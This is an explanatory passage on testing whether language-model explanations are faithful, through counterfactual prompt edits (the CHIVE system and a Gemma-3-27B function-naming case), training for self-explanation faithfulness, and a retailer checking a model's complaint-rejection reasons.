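*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) treats an explanation as a guess to test. The paper's system, CHIVE, uses one language model to look for unexpected behaviour in another, suggest causes and test them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a computer function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had evidently caused the error. This evidence comes from running the edited prompt, so it remains valid even if the model that suggested the edit is unreliable.

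Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change a target model's behaviour. Giving it three tools for reading the target model's internal values did not improve its predictions.

Training helped more. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of such experiments, and the models became better at predicting how edits would affect their own behaviour, including in kinds of test they had not trained on. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for mentioning a changed factor if and only if the change affected its decision. Both approaches update the model's weights, so using them on a closed model requires the provider to do the training or allow it.

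The retailer can test the model's explanations without any training. If an explanation cites the missing receipt, the retailer can run the original complaint, a version with a receipt and a version with a different customer name 50 times each, for about $1.20 in input tokens. Suppose the model returns REJECT in 92% of runs with the original, 4% with a receipt and 92% with the new name. The retailer can then tell the customer that the model would almost certainly have accepted the complaint with a receipt, and that changing the name made no measurable difference.
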